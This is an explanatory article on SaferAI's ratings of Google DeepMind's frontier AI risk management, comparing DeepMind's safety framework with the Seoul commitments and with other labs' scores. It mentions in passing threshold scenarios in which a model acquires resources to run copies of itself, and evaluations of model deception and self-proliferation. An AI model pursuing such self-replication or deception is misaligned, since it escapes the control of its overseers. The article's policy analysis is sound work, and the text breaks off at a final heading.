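# SaferAI's October 2024 "weak" rating of Google DeepMind's risk management

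## The Seoul pledge and the DeepMind framework that SaferAI judged

On 2 October 2024 SaferAI, a French nonprofit, published its first ratings of how well AI companies manage risk. It rated six companies and labelled Google DeepMind "weak", judging it mainly on a seven-page document that DeepMind had published that May. Chow (2024) reported the ratings for TIME in *Some Top AI Labs Have 'Very Weak' Risk Management, Study Finds*.

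Google DeepMind is Google's AI laboratory and the developer of the Gemini models. Its Frontier Safety Framework is an example of a safety framework, the field's term for a company's published policy on how it will test for and limit severe risks from its most capable models. "Severe" has no agreed meaning. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) sets the threshold for catastrophe at 10,000 deaths or $100 billion in economic costs, with the caveat that the figure is somewhat arbitrary and that each developer decides for itself how much risk is acceptable.

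DeepMind published this kind of policy later than its closest rivals, Anthropic and OpenAI, which had both released theirs in 2023. *AI Safety Policies*, an earlier analysis of company policies by the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, gave DeepMind 75%. DeepMind lost points mainly because it was still preparing its policy on "responsible capability scaling", in which a developer defines dangerous levels of ability in advance, tests for them, and prepares safeguards before a model reaches them.

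### The framework of May 2024

DeepMind published the first version of its Frontier Safety Framework on 17 May 2024. In *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework*, Dragan, King and Dafoe (2024) called it exploratory and said the risks it addressed were beyond the reach of models at the time. They aimed to implement it fully by early 2025.

The framework is based on Critical Capability Levels, DeepMind's name for levels of ability at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the company takes measures. The general term is capability threshold, meaning a level of ability that triggers extra safeguards. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* says that staff set these levels by identifying the main ways a model could cause harm in a high-risk domain, then looking for the smallest set of abilities it would need to do so.

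This gave seven levels in four domains:

- **Autonomy:** a model that can acquire resources and use them to run further copies of itself on hardware it rents.
- **Biosecurity:** a model that significantly helps a non-expert develop a known biological threat, and one that helps an expert develop a novel threat.
- **Cybersecurity:** a model that fully automates opportunistic attacks on poorly defended organisations, and one that lets an amateur carry out sophisticated and severe attacks.
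- **Machine learning research:** a model that speeds up algorithmic progress about threefold, and one that could automate the whole of AI research and development at a fraction of the labour cost.

All seven critical capability levels in DeepMind's framework concern misuse by people. DeepMind left the danger of AI systems acting against humans, along with chemical, radiological and nuclear risks, to future versions of the framework.

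DeepMind planned to test its models each time their "effective compute" grew sixfold, and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning (further training of an existing model). Effective compute is a measure that combines model size, data, algorithmic progress and computing power. DeepMind roughly estimated that a sixfold increase corresponds to a model 2 to 2.5 times larger.

DeepMind planned to cover the gaps between scheduled tests with "early warning evaluations", which a model should pass well before it reaches the dangerous level, so a pass is a warning. If C is the effective compute at which a model would reach a Critical Capability Level, DeepMind wanted tests that the model would pass by the time it had C/6. If a model with effective compute E fails such a test, then E is below C/6, so the next scheduled test, at 6E, comes before the model reaches C. The same reasoning applies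 to the three months of fine-tuning. It works only if the testers draw out everything the model can do, and DeepMind listed better techniques for this among its unfinished work.

The framework had two scales of safeguards for a model that passed. The security scale protects the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because a thief may be able to strip out any safeguards. It runs from level 0, ordinary industry practice such as multi-factor authentication, to level 4, at which hardly any human can access the weights. The deployment scale limits what users can get out of a released model. Level 0 is general safety training and filtering, and level 1 adds safeguards aimed at the particular dangerous ability. At level 2, a red team (testers who play the attacker) must show that those safeguards meet a preset target before release. Level 3 would give high confidence that nobody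 can access the ability, but DeepMind described how to achieve this technically as an open research problem.

### One threshold followed through

Cybersecurity shows how much of this was in place in May 2024. DeepMind described the danger clearly enough: at "cyber enablement level 1", a model enables an amateur to mount a severe attack, such as one that disrupts critical national infrastructure. DeepMind reasoned that such attacks took expertise and effort at every step, and that a model good at programming and using tools could help an amateur through the hard ones.

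DeepMind promised to define early warning evaluations but described none, and Albergotti (2024), in *Google DeepMind launches new framework to assess the dangers of AI models*, found the paper light on technical details about how they would work. DeepMind did have relevant research. Lue (2024), in *Looking ahead to the AI Seoul Summit*, mentioned early work on evaluating cybersecurity skills, deception and self-proliferation, and by April 2025 Google DeepMind (2025) had launched a separate framework for cybersecurity evaluations. But the May 2024 document did not specify what score on what task would trigger a warning.

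If a Gemini model set off the alarm, DeepMind would write a response plan based on the test results, its analysis of the threshold and how it meant to release the model. The document does not specify whether that plan might call for, say, security level 2 or level 4, because DeepMind had not yet matched its safeguards to its thresholds. The two sets of levels are numbered separately, so a "level 1" capability does not call for "level 1" security. If the right safeguards were not ready, DeepMind "would put on hold" further development or deployment, or bring in additional protocols, such as a more precise test for the same threshold. The second option is sensible because a first alarm may be false, but it leaves DeepMind to decide, when commercial pressure is greatest, whether an alarm means a halt or another test.

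### How firmly DeepMind worded it

DeepMind wrote that it "will" define evaluations and formulate a response plan, but that it was "aiming" to test at the stated intervals and "exploring" whom to alert when a model crossed a testing threshold. Zach Stein-Perlman, a critic of AI companies' safety plans, went through the framework within days of its release. In *DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is weak and unambitious*, Stein-Perlman (2024) counted many uses of "aim" and none of "commit", and concluded that DeepMind shouldn't get much credit for a plan with no commitments. He thought the risk categories were good and the details on testing were reasonable.

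Rohin Shah, who helped to write the framework, answered Stein-Perlman in the comments. He said some of the gaps were only poor wording. The three-month rule covered models already in use, and "deployment" meant release outside the company. He added that Google already had some of the stronger security measures in place, including a programme against insider threats. Shah did not disagree with the main charge. He said DeepMind preferred to try the framework out for a while first, because the science was young and best practice would change.

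Later in 2024 Shah, Farquhar and Dragan (2024), in *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind*, said that critics were accurate on this point, but that what matters is whether the work gets done. They pointed to tests on Gemini 1.5 that they thought sufficient to rule out extreme risk with high confidence. That is a good answer about DeepMind's conduct in 2024, when by its own account its models were well short of the thresholds, but a weaker one about what it would do once a model got close, which is the situation a safety framework exists for. Shah, Farquhar and Dragan also listed the missing link between thresholds and safeguards as a high priority.

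### What the companies promised in Seoul

The British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 21 May 2024, the opening day of the AI Seoul Summit and four days after DeepMind published its framework. Sixteen companies had agreed to them: nine from the United States (Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM, xAI and Inflection AI), two from South Korea (Samsung Electronics and Naver), two from the United Arab Emirates (G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute), and one each from Canada (Cohere), France (Mistral AI) and China (Zhipu.ai). The text of the commitments lists Google without mentioning DeepMind, but the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists "Google / Google DeepMind" and quotes DeepMind's general counsel in support. More organisations had joined by February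 2025.

The Seoul commitments are voluntary and include no penalty for breaking them. In the same press release, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio welcomed them and said that regulation would have to accompany them. According to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company committed to publishing a safety framework focused on severe risks by the next summit, which France held in Paris in February 2025. Companies could change their approach later if they explained the change publicly.

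The Seoul pledge has eight numbered paragraphs grouped under three outcomes. Paragraphs I to V cover risk management, VI covers accountability inside the company, and VII and VIII cover transparency to outsiders.

Under paragraph I of the Seoul pledge, companies assess the risks of their models across the whole life cycle, including before release and, as appropriate, before and during training. This has to begin with **risk identification**, the search for ways a model could cause harm, including ways not yet known. Known dangers can come from the research literature. To find unknown ones, SaferAI's post on the rating, *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management*, recommends **open-ended red teaming**, in which people look for new kinds of danger without confining themselves to a list. SaferAI's later criteria, in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025), score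 the searches for known and unknown dangers separately and cover whether the people looking for unknown ones have enough expertise, time and access to the model. The Seoul signatories also affirmed that they would red-team for "severe and novel threats". DeepMind's framework mentions red-teaming, but as a way to check whether safeguards against an already listed danger hold up.

In Paragraph II, which matters most for the later dispute, companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be "intolerable" unless adequately mitigated, explain how they chose them, give specific examples, and take input from trusted actors, including their home governments as appropriate. Such a threshold is close to what risk managers call a **risk tolerance**, the level of risk a company declares acceptable, ideally stated as a probability and a severity of harm. The Future of Life Institute's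 *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) sets out three grades of precision. A company can describe its tolerance in words, attach a probability to a described scenario, or put numbers on both severity and probability and multiply them. As a hypothetical example of the third, a company might accept at most a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of a cyberattack that kills 1,000 people, which comes to 0.1 expected deaths a year.

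A Critical Capability Level describes what a model can do, but not how likely harm is or how much of it DeepMind would accept. SaferAI holds that any company choosing a capability threshold has implicitly chosen a risk tolerance. Yet a note to the Seoul commitments expressly allows companies to define thresholds by model capabilities, estimates of risk or several other factors, so DeepMind's thresholds could satisfy the Seoul text and still fall short of SaferAI's standard. DeepMind also had no official figure to adopt. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* records that 27 nations had only just agreed, at the same summit, to start developing shared thresholds.

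Under paragraphs III and IV of the Seoul pledge, companies explain how they will keep risks within the thresholds and what they will do if a model exceeds them. In the extreme, they commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no safeguard is good enough. Four days earlier, Dragan and colleagues had written that DeepMind's response to a warning should consider the overall balance of benefits and risks. A company that weighs benefits can in principle accept any risk for a large enough gain, whereas the Seoul text limits risk regardless of the gain. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that in July 2026 outside reviewers found that DeepMind and three other companies had weakened or eliminated earlier commitments to pause.

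Paragraph VI concerns **risk governance**, meaning who in a company decides about risk, who checks those decisions, and what the company reports outside. Companies promised to assign roles, responsibilities and sufficient resources. SaferAI left internal governance out of its first rating and added it in 2025. Under paragraph VII, companies report publicly on how they carry out the preceding commitments, except where disclosure would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree that outweighs the benefit to society. Under paragraph VIII, they explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part.

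| Seoul commitment | What DeepMind's May 2024 framework already had | What it left vague |
|---|---|---|
| I. Assess risks across the life cycle | Repeated tests tied to compute and fine-tuning | The tests themselves; any search for unlisted dangers |
| II. Set thresholds for intolerable risk | Seven Critical Capability Levels, each with a rationale | Probability and severity of harm; input from governments |
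| III. Explain safeguards | Five security levels, four deployment levels | Which level goes with which threshold |
| IV. Say what happens at a threshold | A response plan; a possible hold | When a hold is certain |
| V. Keep improving | A list of future work | Dates for most of it |
| VI. Assign roles and resources | Nothing specific | Who decides, and who checks |
| VII. Report publicly | The framework itself | Whether DeepMind would publish test results |
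| VIII. Explain the part outsiders play | A plan to explore the question | Which outsiders, and with what powers |

METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models and had advised DeepMind on this approach, judged the framework more generously. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (August 2024) counts it among three existing sets of "detailed public commitments" that include the elements of paragraphs I to IV. The first four rows of the table support METR's claim about the elements. The word "commitments" is harder to defend because DeepMind's own safety team had disclaimed it.

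None of the gaps breached the Seoul pledge when SaferAI published its rating, because the companies still had four months to meet it. DeepMind replaced the May text with *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025) on 4 February 2025, shortly before the Paris summit.

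## How SaferAI reached its October 2024 rating

Siméon Campos founded SaferAI and directed its work on ratings. SCAI's *Siméon CAMPOS* (2025), a short biography from a Singapore conference on AI, lists him as an expert at ISO/IEC and CEN-CENELEC, which write international and European technical standards. According to Chow, most of SaferAI's money came from the tech nonprofit Founders Pledge and the investor Jaan Tallinn. SaferAI also belonged to the US AI Safety Consortium, which the White House had created in February 2024.

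Campos told Chow that the ratings would "fill a hole" until governments did their own assessments of the companies. California's governor had just vetoed a bill to regulate the industry. Yoshua Bengio, who had welcomed the Seoul commitments in May, also endorsed the ratings, writing that "[w]e can't let [the companies] grade their own homework".

### The scale and the results

SaferAI scored companies' risk management from 0 to 5, where 0 meant non-existent and anything above 4 counted as strong. It looked at three dimensions. For risk identification, it asked whether a company drew on the research literature, searched for dangers that nobody had listed, and worked out step by step how each could lead to harm. For risk tolerance and analysis, it asked whether the company had stated how much risk it would accept, and whether its capability thresholds and safeguard targets followed from that.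 For risk mitigation, it looked for concrete plans to prevent misuse and theft, and evidence that they would be enough. This included plans for models so capable that tests could no longer rule out danger, for which a company would need positive evidence of safety.

SaferAI based its ratings on material the companies had published. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a later SaferAI paper, describes the first edition of the ratings as covering research papers and system cards (the reports that companies publish about individual models) as well as safety frameworks. SaferAI's researchers used these documents to assess the companies' red teaming and did none of their own. TIME had to correct its article on this point.

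Anthropic came first with 2.2 out of 5, which SaferAI labelled "moderate". It rated OpenAI and Google DeepMind "weak", and Meta and Mistral AI "very weak". xAI scored 0 because, Campos said, it had published almost nothing about risk management.

Chow gives no number for DeepMind. A figure of about 1.5 out of 5 and DeepMind's scores on the three dimensions are unconfirmed. The ranking shows only that DeepMind scored below Anthropic's 2.2. The 1.5 is also easy to confuse with the 1.55 that DeepMind received two months later in the Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index 2024* (2024), which used different criteria and the American grade-point scale, with a maximum of 4.3.

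### No search for unlisted dangers

SaferAI directed its two main criticisms at DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic as a group. One was that the companies had no systematic way of identifying risks.

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) set out the method more fully four months after the rating. Under the framework, a company should start from published lists of AI risks and drop a risk only if scientists agree that it is negligible or unlikely to apply to the model. People inside and outside the company should then do open-ended red teaming. If they find something serious, the company should review it more and more closely and revise its estimate of the risk if necessary.

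Campos and colleagues give the example of long context, a model's ability to take in a large amount of text at once. A model that can read many papers supplied by the user may be able to help with biological weapons even if it didn't learn the material in training. A company that assumes a model can help only through what it learned in training, and tests only for that knowledge, would miss this.

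DeepMind's staff looked for ways a model could cause harm, but only within four domains they had already chosen. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* based this choice on "preliminary analyses" and did not describe how the company would discover a fifth domain. The candidates the company named for later versions were all familiar dangers, including chemical, radiological and nuclear risks. It already tested its models for those three, so it evidently did not think them negligible.

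The framework said staff would consider "additional risks flagged by the review" when drawing up a response plan, which counts slightly in DeepMind's favour. However, they would draw up a plan only after a model had passed a test for one of the seven listed abilities, so an unlisted dangerous ability would not trigger one.

SaferAI was therefore right about the framework's wording. The gap was common across the industry. A year later, Stelling and colleagues still found no company that had committed to a process for identifying new kinds of risk.

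### No stated tolerance behind the thresholds

SaferAI also criticized the companies for setting capability thresholds without stating how much risk they would accept. It considered defining acceptable risk the most important part of risk management, and the part where companies fell furthest short.

DeepMind gave a written rationale for each of its seven Critical Capability Levels. It reasoned, for example, that a model that closed the gaps in an amateur's knowledge of biological weapons "could significantly increase society's vulnerability to fatal attacks". This explains why the ability is dangerous, but none of the seven rationales includes a probability, number of deaths or sum of money.

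DeepMind came closest to setting a risk tolerance at deployment level 2, where safeguards should keep "numbers of incidents below a prespecified amount". A cap on incidents is a kind of risk tolerance, but DeepMind did not give the amount or define how serious an incident would have to be. It meant to set the target based on the capability and how it released the model. The cap also did not address stolen models. This criticism therefore holds as well, although DeepMind had planned to set a number. It also listed "greater precision in risk modeling" among its future work.

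DeepMind later added language on both points. In an update to the framework, Google DeepMind (2025) described assessments that include "systematic risk identification" and "explicit determinations of risk acceptability". An explicit determination can be made in words alone, so it does not have to involve a probability.

### Why SaferAI thinks every threshold hides a tolerance

SaferAI argues that a company inevitably chooses a risk tolerance, even if it doesn't write it down. It describes a conversation its staff had often had about Anthropic's safety levels. One person thinks the safeguards planned for a certain level are too weak, because of a scenario that could kill more than a million people. The other puts the chance of that scenario at 5% and, when asked, calls this acceptable because it would be hard to get much lower and inaction is at least as risky. Their disagreement has shifted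 from what the model can do to how likely a disaster is and what likelihood is tolerable, and testing the model will not settle the last question.

Let R(c, s) be the chance per year of a catastrophe from a model with capability c and safeguards s. A company that declares s good enough for c has accepted R(c, s), whatever its value.

This seems partly correct. It shows that the company has accepted some level of risk, but not that the company knows what the level is or that its thresholds for biology and cybersecurity imply the same one. These are also reasons to ask for a number, since a company that didn't know its level of risk, or had set inconsistent thresholds, would find out when it tried to write one down.

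DeepMind's risk tolerance was harder to assess than Anthropic's in October 2024. DeepMind had published capability thresholds without matching safeguards, so outsiders could not work out even an implicit tolerance. Stein-Perlman had met the same problem in May. In *DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is weak and unambitious*, he thought the thresholds felt high, but said nobody could call them too high without knowing which safeguards went with them.

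### From a tolerance to a safeguard: a worked example

Campos and colleagues write that once a company has fixed any two of the tolerance, the capability threshold and the safeguard, the third follows. The example below, in which every number is invented, shows how this works for a danger like the one in DeepMind's "cyber enablement level 1".

Suppose a company will accept at most a 1% chance per year that its model helps amateurs carry out a cyberattack causing $500 million or more in damage. Its staff describe a scenario in which a group decides to attack a power company, gets the model to help despite the safeguards, breaks into the control systems, and does damage on that scale. They estimate how many groups will try each year and how likely each later step is, given the one before. When the risk is small, multiplying these four figures gives roughly the chance of at least one such attack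 in a year.

| All figures invented | Model A, ordinary filters | Model B, ordinary filters | Model B, stronger safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups that try each year | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Chance that a group gets the model's help | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| Chance that it then breaks in | 2% | 4% | 4% |
| Chance that a break-in causes $500 million in damage | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Risk per year | about 1% | about 2% | about 1% |

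Model A only just stays within the tolerance, so its ability is the capability threshold for a company with ordinary filters. Model B is twice as useful to a group trying to break in, so before releasing it the company needs a safeguard that halves the share of groups that get its help, from 50% to 25%. If the company released model B with ordinary filters and called them adequate, it would be accepting a risk of 2% a year without writing the figure down.

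Filters are not enough by themselves, so the company also needs a target for security. If thieves stole model B and published its weights, every group could get its help, and the risk would rise to about 4%.

The developer also needs a way to tell when it has built model B. Campos and colleagues suggest asking experts which hacking tasks a model would have to complete to raise a criminal group's chance of success by a given amount. Those tasks become the test, and a score on it becomes the threshold. In their own example, which they also label fictional, a model scores 60% on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks. That model needs level 3 on a published security scale to keep the chance of $500 million in damage below 1% a year.

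DeepMind's May 2024 framework described the danger, the first part of this chain, but set no risk tolerance, gave no estimates for the steps and included no matching safeguard.

### Are the numbers worth having?

One could object that nobody knows these probabilities. Small errors in them also multiply. If each of the four figures in the last column of the table were a third of its true value, the expected number of attacks would be 0.81 a year instead of 0.01, or 81 times as high.

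Aviation, one of the industries SaferAI takes as a model, is much better placed to measure risk than AI. The US Federal Aviation Administration requires catastrophic failures to occur less than once per billion flight hours, or about 114,000 years of continuous flying, and the industry has a long accident record to learn from. AI has no record of catastrophes, and Campos and colleagues concede that current methods cannot rigorously show that a given safeguard keeps risk below a given tolerance. A year later, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) still described a lack of stable scientific consensus, though it also supported SaferAI's complaint that AI companies' practices often depart from established risk management.

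SaferAI's reply draws on the history of nuclear power. Nuclear engineers use probabilistic risk assessment, in which they trace the possible consequences of a fault forward and the possible causes of a failure backward, and estimate the likelihood of each path. SaferAI accepts that the early estimates may have been poor, but says that producing them pushed experts to publish their methods, invite outside criticism, and refine the estimates with regulators. It credits this process with a much better understanding of how reactors fail and with better safety measures. It suspects that some AI companies already make such estimates but don't publish them because the numbers seem unserious.

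The nuclear precedent is a good argument for publishing rough estimates, but a weaker one for treating them as firm limits from the start. Attackers, unlike reactor parts, change their behaviour to get around safety systems. Nuclear companies also had regulators to check their figures, which AI companies mostly lacked in 2024. A company that sets its own tolerance and makes its own estimates can adjust either one until its model passes. Campos and colleagues would prefer regulators to set the tolerance through a democratic process, and see company tolerances as a stopgap. In the short term, they would also accept a number for the probability alone, such as a 10% chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure.

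Marking companies down on this point in 2024 was also a problem because they had no established procedure to copy. SaferAI acknowledged that little public research existed on how to connect AI abilities with levels of risk, and it had only just begun a project to develop a method, starting with cyberattacks. A low score fairly reflected how far a company was from nuclear or aviation practice, but it was a less fair measure of the company's effort.

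Still, DeepMind's researchers had already published predictions of future AI capabilities from a team of expert forecasters, as Dragan and colleagues mention. Predicting harm is harder than predicting capabilities, because harm depends on what attackers and defenders do. But DeepMind could have asked forecasters about one of its seven thresholds and published the range of their answers.

### Documents and practice

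A rating based on published material can also miss what a company does in practice. The clearest case is xAI, which scored 0. Campos hoped the company would publish something within six months so that SaferAI could raise the score.

The Future of Life Institute's index gives some idea of how far DeepMind's practice could differ from its documents. The institute's panel of experts gave DeepMind 0.80 for its safety framework, slightly below OpenAI's 0.90 and far below Anthropic's 1.67. On current harms, a category that included tests of how companies' models behave, DeepMind scored 2.50 and came second to Anthropic. Its models had the strongest defences against attempts to bypass their safeguards in the benchmarks the institute used. These tests concern today's misuse more than future catastrophes, so they do not refute SaferAI's rating, but they suggest that DeepMind was better at protecting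 its models than at writing a policy for severe risks.

SaferAI's first edition allowed for this to some extent by counting research papers and system cards. Stelling and colleagues explain that SaferAI later restricted itself to the frameworks because companies publish very different amounts, which could favour the larger ones. An old paper may also describe an experiment that the company has since dropped. They cite Anthropic, which described open-ended red teaming in 2022 but might no longer have been doing it.

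Stelling and colleagues admit that a company with good private practices may score lower than one with worse practices and clearer documents, but they say their criteria cover things a company ought to make public. That is reasonable if the purpose is to let outsiders hold companies to account. "Weak" is therefore best read as a judgement on what DeepMind had shown the public, rather than on how safely it operated.

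### Why SaferAI left out governance

SaferAI did not score internal governance in October 2024 because governance influences everything else it was scoring. For example, a company with an independent risk officer might set better thresholds and test its models more carefully, and it would already earn marks for both. Scoring governance separately could reward the company twice. SaferAI still considered governance important and planned to include it in the next edition.

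Double counting is a bigger concern for a company's practices than for its documents. A company can publish precise thresholds without naming anyone with the power to stop a release, and a reader would want to know about both. By February 2025, Campos and colleagues had added governance as the fourth part of their framework, alongside the three SaferAI had used to rate DeepMind.

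## The second rating in 2025 and the criticism of governance

SaferAI published its second ratings on 17 July 2025. TIME reported that Anthropic came first with 35%, ahead of OpenAI (33%), Meta (22%), Google DeepMind (20%) and xAI (18%). DeepMind had been second in October 2024, but OpenAI and Meta had since overtaken it. SaferAI rated no company better than "weak".

### What changed in the method

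The first edition had scored companies from 0 to 5 on three dimensions. For the second, SaferAI used 65 criteria and scored each as a percentage. According to Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025), 0% meant that a company's framework did not mention the criterion, and 100% meant exemplary practice.

SaferAI weighted the criteria by importance and grouped them into four dimensions, each worth a quarter of the total. Risk identification kept its name, and risk governance was new. Risk analysis and evaluation covers risk tolerance and the thresholds that should follow from it, while risk treatment covers safeguards and how a company monitors them. According to the Future of Life Institute's newsletter, SaferAI rated twelve companies, twice as many as in 2024.

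SaferAI also narrowed its evidence to the companies' frameworks. It assessed DeepMind on version 2.0, from February 2025, whereas the earlier rating had used version 1.0, research papers and system cards. Stelling and colleagues add that SaferAI gives fewer marks for "we may consider" than for "we will", which lowers the score of a company that words its plans as cautiously as DeepMind does.

The fall in DeepMind's score from about 28% in 2024 to 20% in 2025 doesn't measure how much its risk management got worse, because SaferAI had changed the criteria, the dimensions and the evidence, and DeepMind had rewritten its framework. SaferAI's researchers told TIME that the more detailed method accounted for some of the differences in scores. The 2024 figure is inferred from TIME, which gives Meta's score that year as 14%, and Semafor, which reports that DeepMind's was twice Meta's. It corresponds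 to 1.4 on the old scale, close to the unconfirmed figure of 1.5.

The new governance dimension probably explains only part of the fall. In the scores SaferAI published that December, DeepMind averages about 20% with governance and 23% without it.

### How DeepMind got 3% for risk tolerance

SaferAI's main complaint in 2024 was that companies set capability thresholds without saying how much risk they would accept. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute published a score sheet for risk analysis that quantifies this complaint.

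| Criterion | Weight within its group | DeepMind's score |
|---|---|---|
| **Stating a tolerance (80%)** | | |
| In words, at least | 1/3 | 10% |
| With a probability attached | 1/3 | 0% |
| With numbers for both severity and probability | 1/3 | 0% |
| **Process for setting it (20%)** | | |
| Consulting the public or regulators | 1/2 | 0% |
| Justifying departures from other industries' norms | 1/2 | 0% |

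The first three scores average 3.3%. Multiplying by 80% gives 2.7%, and the second group adds nothing, so the result rounds to 3%.

Tolerance makes up 35% of the dimension. The other 65% covers putting it into practice through thresholds, matching safeguards and a policy on pausing. DeepMind scored 47% on this second part, the highest of the five companies on the sheet, and about 31% on the two parts combined. It therefore had the best-developed thresholds of the five but had written almost nothing about the level of risk they were meant to enforce.

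Full marks for tolerance would have added about 8.5 points to DeepMind's overall score and put it well ahead of Meta. But a company can easily state a tolerance without doing much else. xAI got 57% for tolerance on the same sheet, but only 5% for risk identification on the Future of Life Institute's companion sheet. Stelling and colleagues note that xAI then released its Grok 4 model without a model card, despite promising in its framework to share test results.

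### Campos's explanation and DeepMind's reply

Campos told TIME that Google did some good safety research but scored comparatively low because it made few solid commitments in its policies. He also criticised the company for releasing Gemini 2.5 without safety information.

A DeepMind spokesperson replied that the ratings and a Future of Life Institute study published the same day did not account for all of the company's safety work. The spokesperson said the company's approach "extends well beyond what's captured".

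That is true of SaferAI's second edition, which had stopped counting research. Stelling and colleagues compare it with AI Lab Watch, Zach Stein-Perlman's scorecard of AI companies, and the difference shows how much this matters. AI Lab Watch covers a wider range of safety practices and gives DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. SaferAI puts Meta slightly ahead of DeepMind because Meta made more explicit written commitments to identify how harm could occur and to monitor models after release.

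But the reply doesn't address Campos's complaint, which was about what DeepMind had committed to do. He had already granted that the research was good. The statement in TIME didn't include any commitment that SaferAI had overlooked. Rohin Shah and his colleagues at DeepMind had given a fuller defence in 2024, accepting the point about commitments but arguing that the work itself mattered more.

### The scores in the December 2025 paper

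Stelling and colleagues published a detailed account of the scoring in December 2025 and revised it in 2026. By then DeepMind had issued version 3.0 of its framework, and they scored that version.

| Dimension | DeepMind | Median of 12 companies | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 22% | 16% | OpenAI, 32% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 21% | 17% | OpenAI, 28% |
| Risk treatment | 27% | 21% | Anthropic, 41% |
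| Risk governance | 12% | 20% | Anthropic, 49% |
| Overall | 20% | 18% | Anthropic, 34% |

The overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic. DeepMind came fifth, behind Meta and the Emirati company G42, whose framework SaferAI had helped to write. DeepMind scored above the median in every area except governance.

DeepMind did well on known dangers. It was the only company to cover all four areas SaferAI looked for: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and automated AI research. It also had the best security thresholds of the twelve companies, because it tied them to the research institute RAND's security levels and explained each choice. It scored 0% on the search for unlisted dangers, as it had in July, and no company scored above 10%.

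DeepMind's overall score was 20% in both July and December, but its score for risk analysis fell from 31% to 21%. One large drop was in its score for describing its capability thresholds clearly in words, which fell from 90% to 25%. Stelling and colleagues attribute the lower mark to vaguer definitions in version 3.0, but stricter marking seems to have contributed too. SaferAI had changed the criterion's wording from "most risks" to "all risks", and OpenAI and Anthropic both fell from 90% to 50% on it without revising their frameworks. If the stricter marking lowered DeepMind's score by the same 40 points, the new text accounts for the other 25.

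### Who decides, and who can object

DeepMind's 12% for governance was the third-lowest score, ahead of only Magic and Cohere. SaferAI built it from six parts.

| Part | Weight | DeepMind | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision-making | 25% | 13% | A process for release decisions, but no named owners of risks, management risk committee or incident procedure |
| Advice and challenge | 20% | 14% | A system for tracking capabilities, but no risk officer and nobody assigned to challenge management |
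| Audit | 20% | 10% | A yearly review by unspecified bodies; outside experts only "as needed" |
| Oversight | 20% | 5% | No board committee for risk |
| Culture | 10% | 12% | No procedure for staff to report concerns |
| Transparency | 5% | 28% | A list of what it might tell governments, but little on its own structure |

The weighted scores add up to 11.7%, which confirms the published figure.

SaferAI wants the people who assess a risk to be separate from the people who decide on a release, so that commercial pressure is less likely to override safety. Under version 3.0, if a Gemini model reaches DeepMind's cybersecurity threshold shortly before a planned launch, staff write a safety case, a structured argument that the model is safe enough to release. The "appropriate governance function" then decides whether the argument is adequate. Outsiders cannot tell whether this function is a product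 executive, a safety council or the board, or what staff who disagreed with the decision could do about it.

OpenAI's framework is clearer about who decides. Its Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, and its leadership decides. A board committee can then review the decision, and the board can reverse it. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decide, and staff can report breaches of the policy to that officer anonymously. Outsiders can tell whom to hold responsible under either arrangement, though neither guarantees a good decision. OpenAI's leaders, for example, can act without the advisory group.

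DeepMind has less excuse on governance than on risk tolerance, where companies had no established method to copy. Banks, airlines and nuclear operators have long had risk officers, board risk committees and internal auditors. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company matching the best existing framework on every criterion would score 75% for governance but only 39% for risk analysis. They suggest that companies may not have adopted existing governance practices, whereas methods for risk analysis may still need to be invented.

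Stelling and colleagues allow that Google may have a good deal of corporate oversight that it never described in a document about AI models. Microsoft and Amazon, also large companies with established corporate governance, scored only 25% and 21%. One explanation they offer is that such companies haven't carried their governance experience over into their frameworks. The 12% is therefore weak evidence about how DeepMind makes decisions, but much better evidence that outsiders could not check them.

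Version 2.0 of DeepMind's framework named three bodies that could review its decisions: the Google DeepMind AGI Safety Council, the Google DeepMind Responsibility and Safety Council, and the Google Trust & Compliance Council. Version 3.0 replaced the names with general phrases, and SaferAI lowered the score for advice and challenge to 10% as a result. The paper's summary of DeepMind is inconsistent with this score, because it still praises the company for its many councils. The detailed scoring fits version 3.0 better. None of this shows that DeepMind abolished the councils.

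### What DeepMind changed between 2025 and 2026

After version 2.0, DeepMind released version 3.0 on 22 September 2025 and version 3.1 on 17 April 2026. Some of the changes match SaferAI's criticisms, but DeepMind had other reasons to revise the framework. Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI must supply a framework that meets set criteria, and California requires large developers to publish one.

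Version 2.0 matched security levels to capability thresholds, which filled the most obvious gap in the 2024 text. SaferAI gave DeepMind 75% for this in July 2025. Outsiders could now see which security level DeepMind thought a given capability required, and so begin to judge how much risk the company was accepting.

DeepMind also dropped some things that SaferAI valued. According to Stelling and colleagues, since version 1.0 DeepMind has removed its target date for implementation, made some safeguards depend on the rest of the industry adopting them, and replaced its fixed testing schedule with "regular" evaluations. DeepMind scored 10%, while the South Korean company Naver scored 90% for testing every three months or whenever performance grows sixfold, which is very close to the schedule DeepMind gave up.

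#### Risk identification

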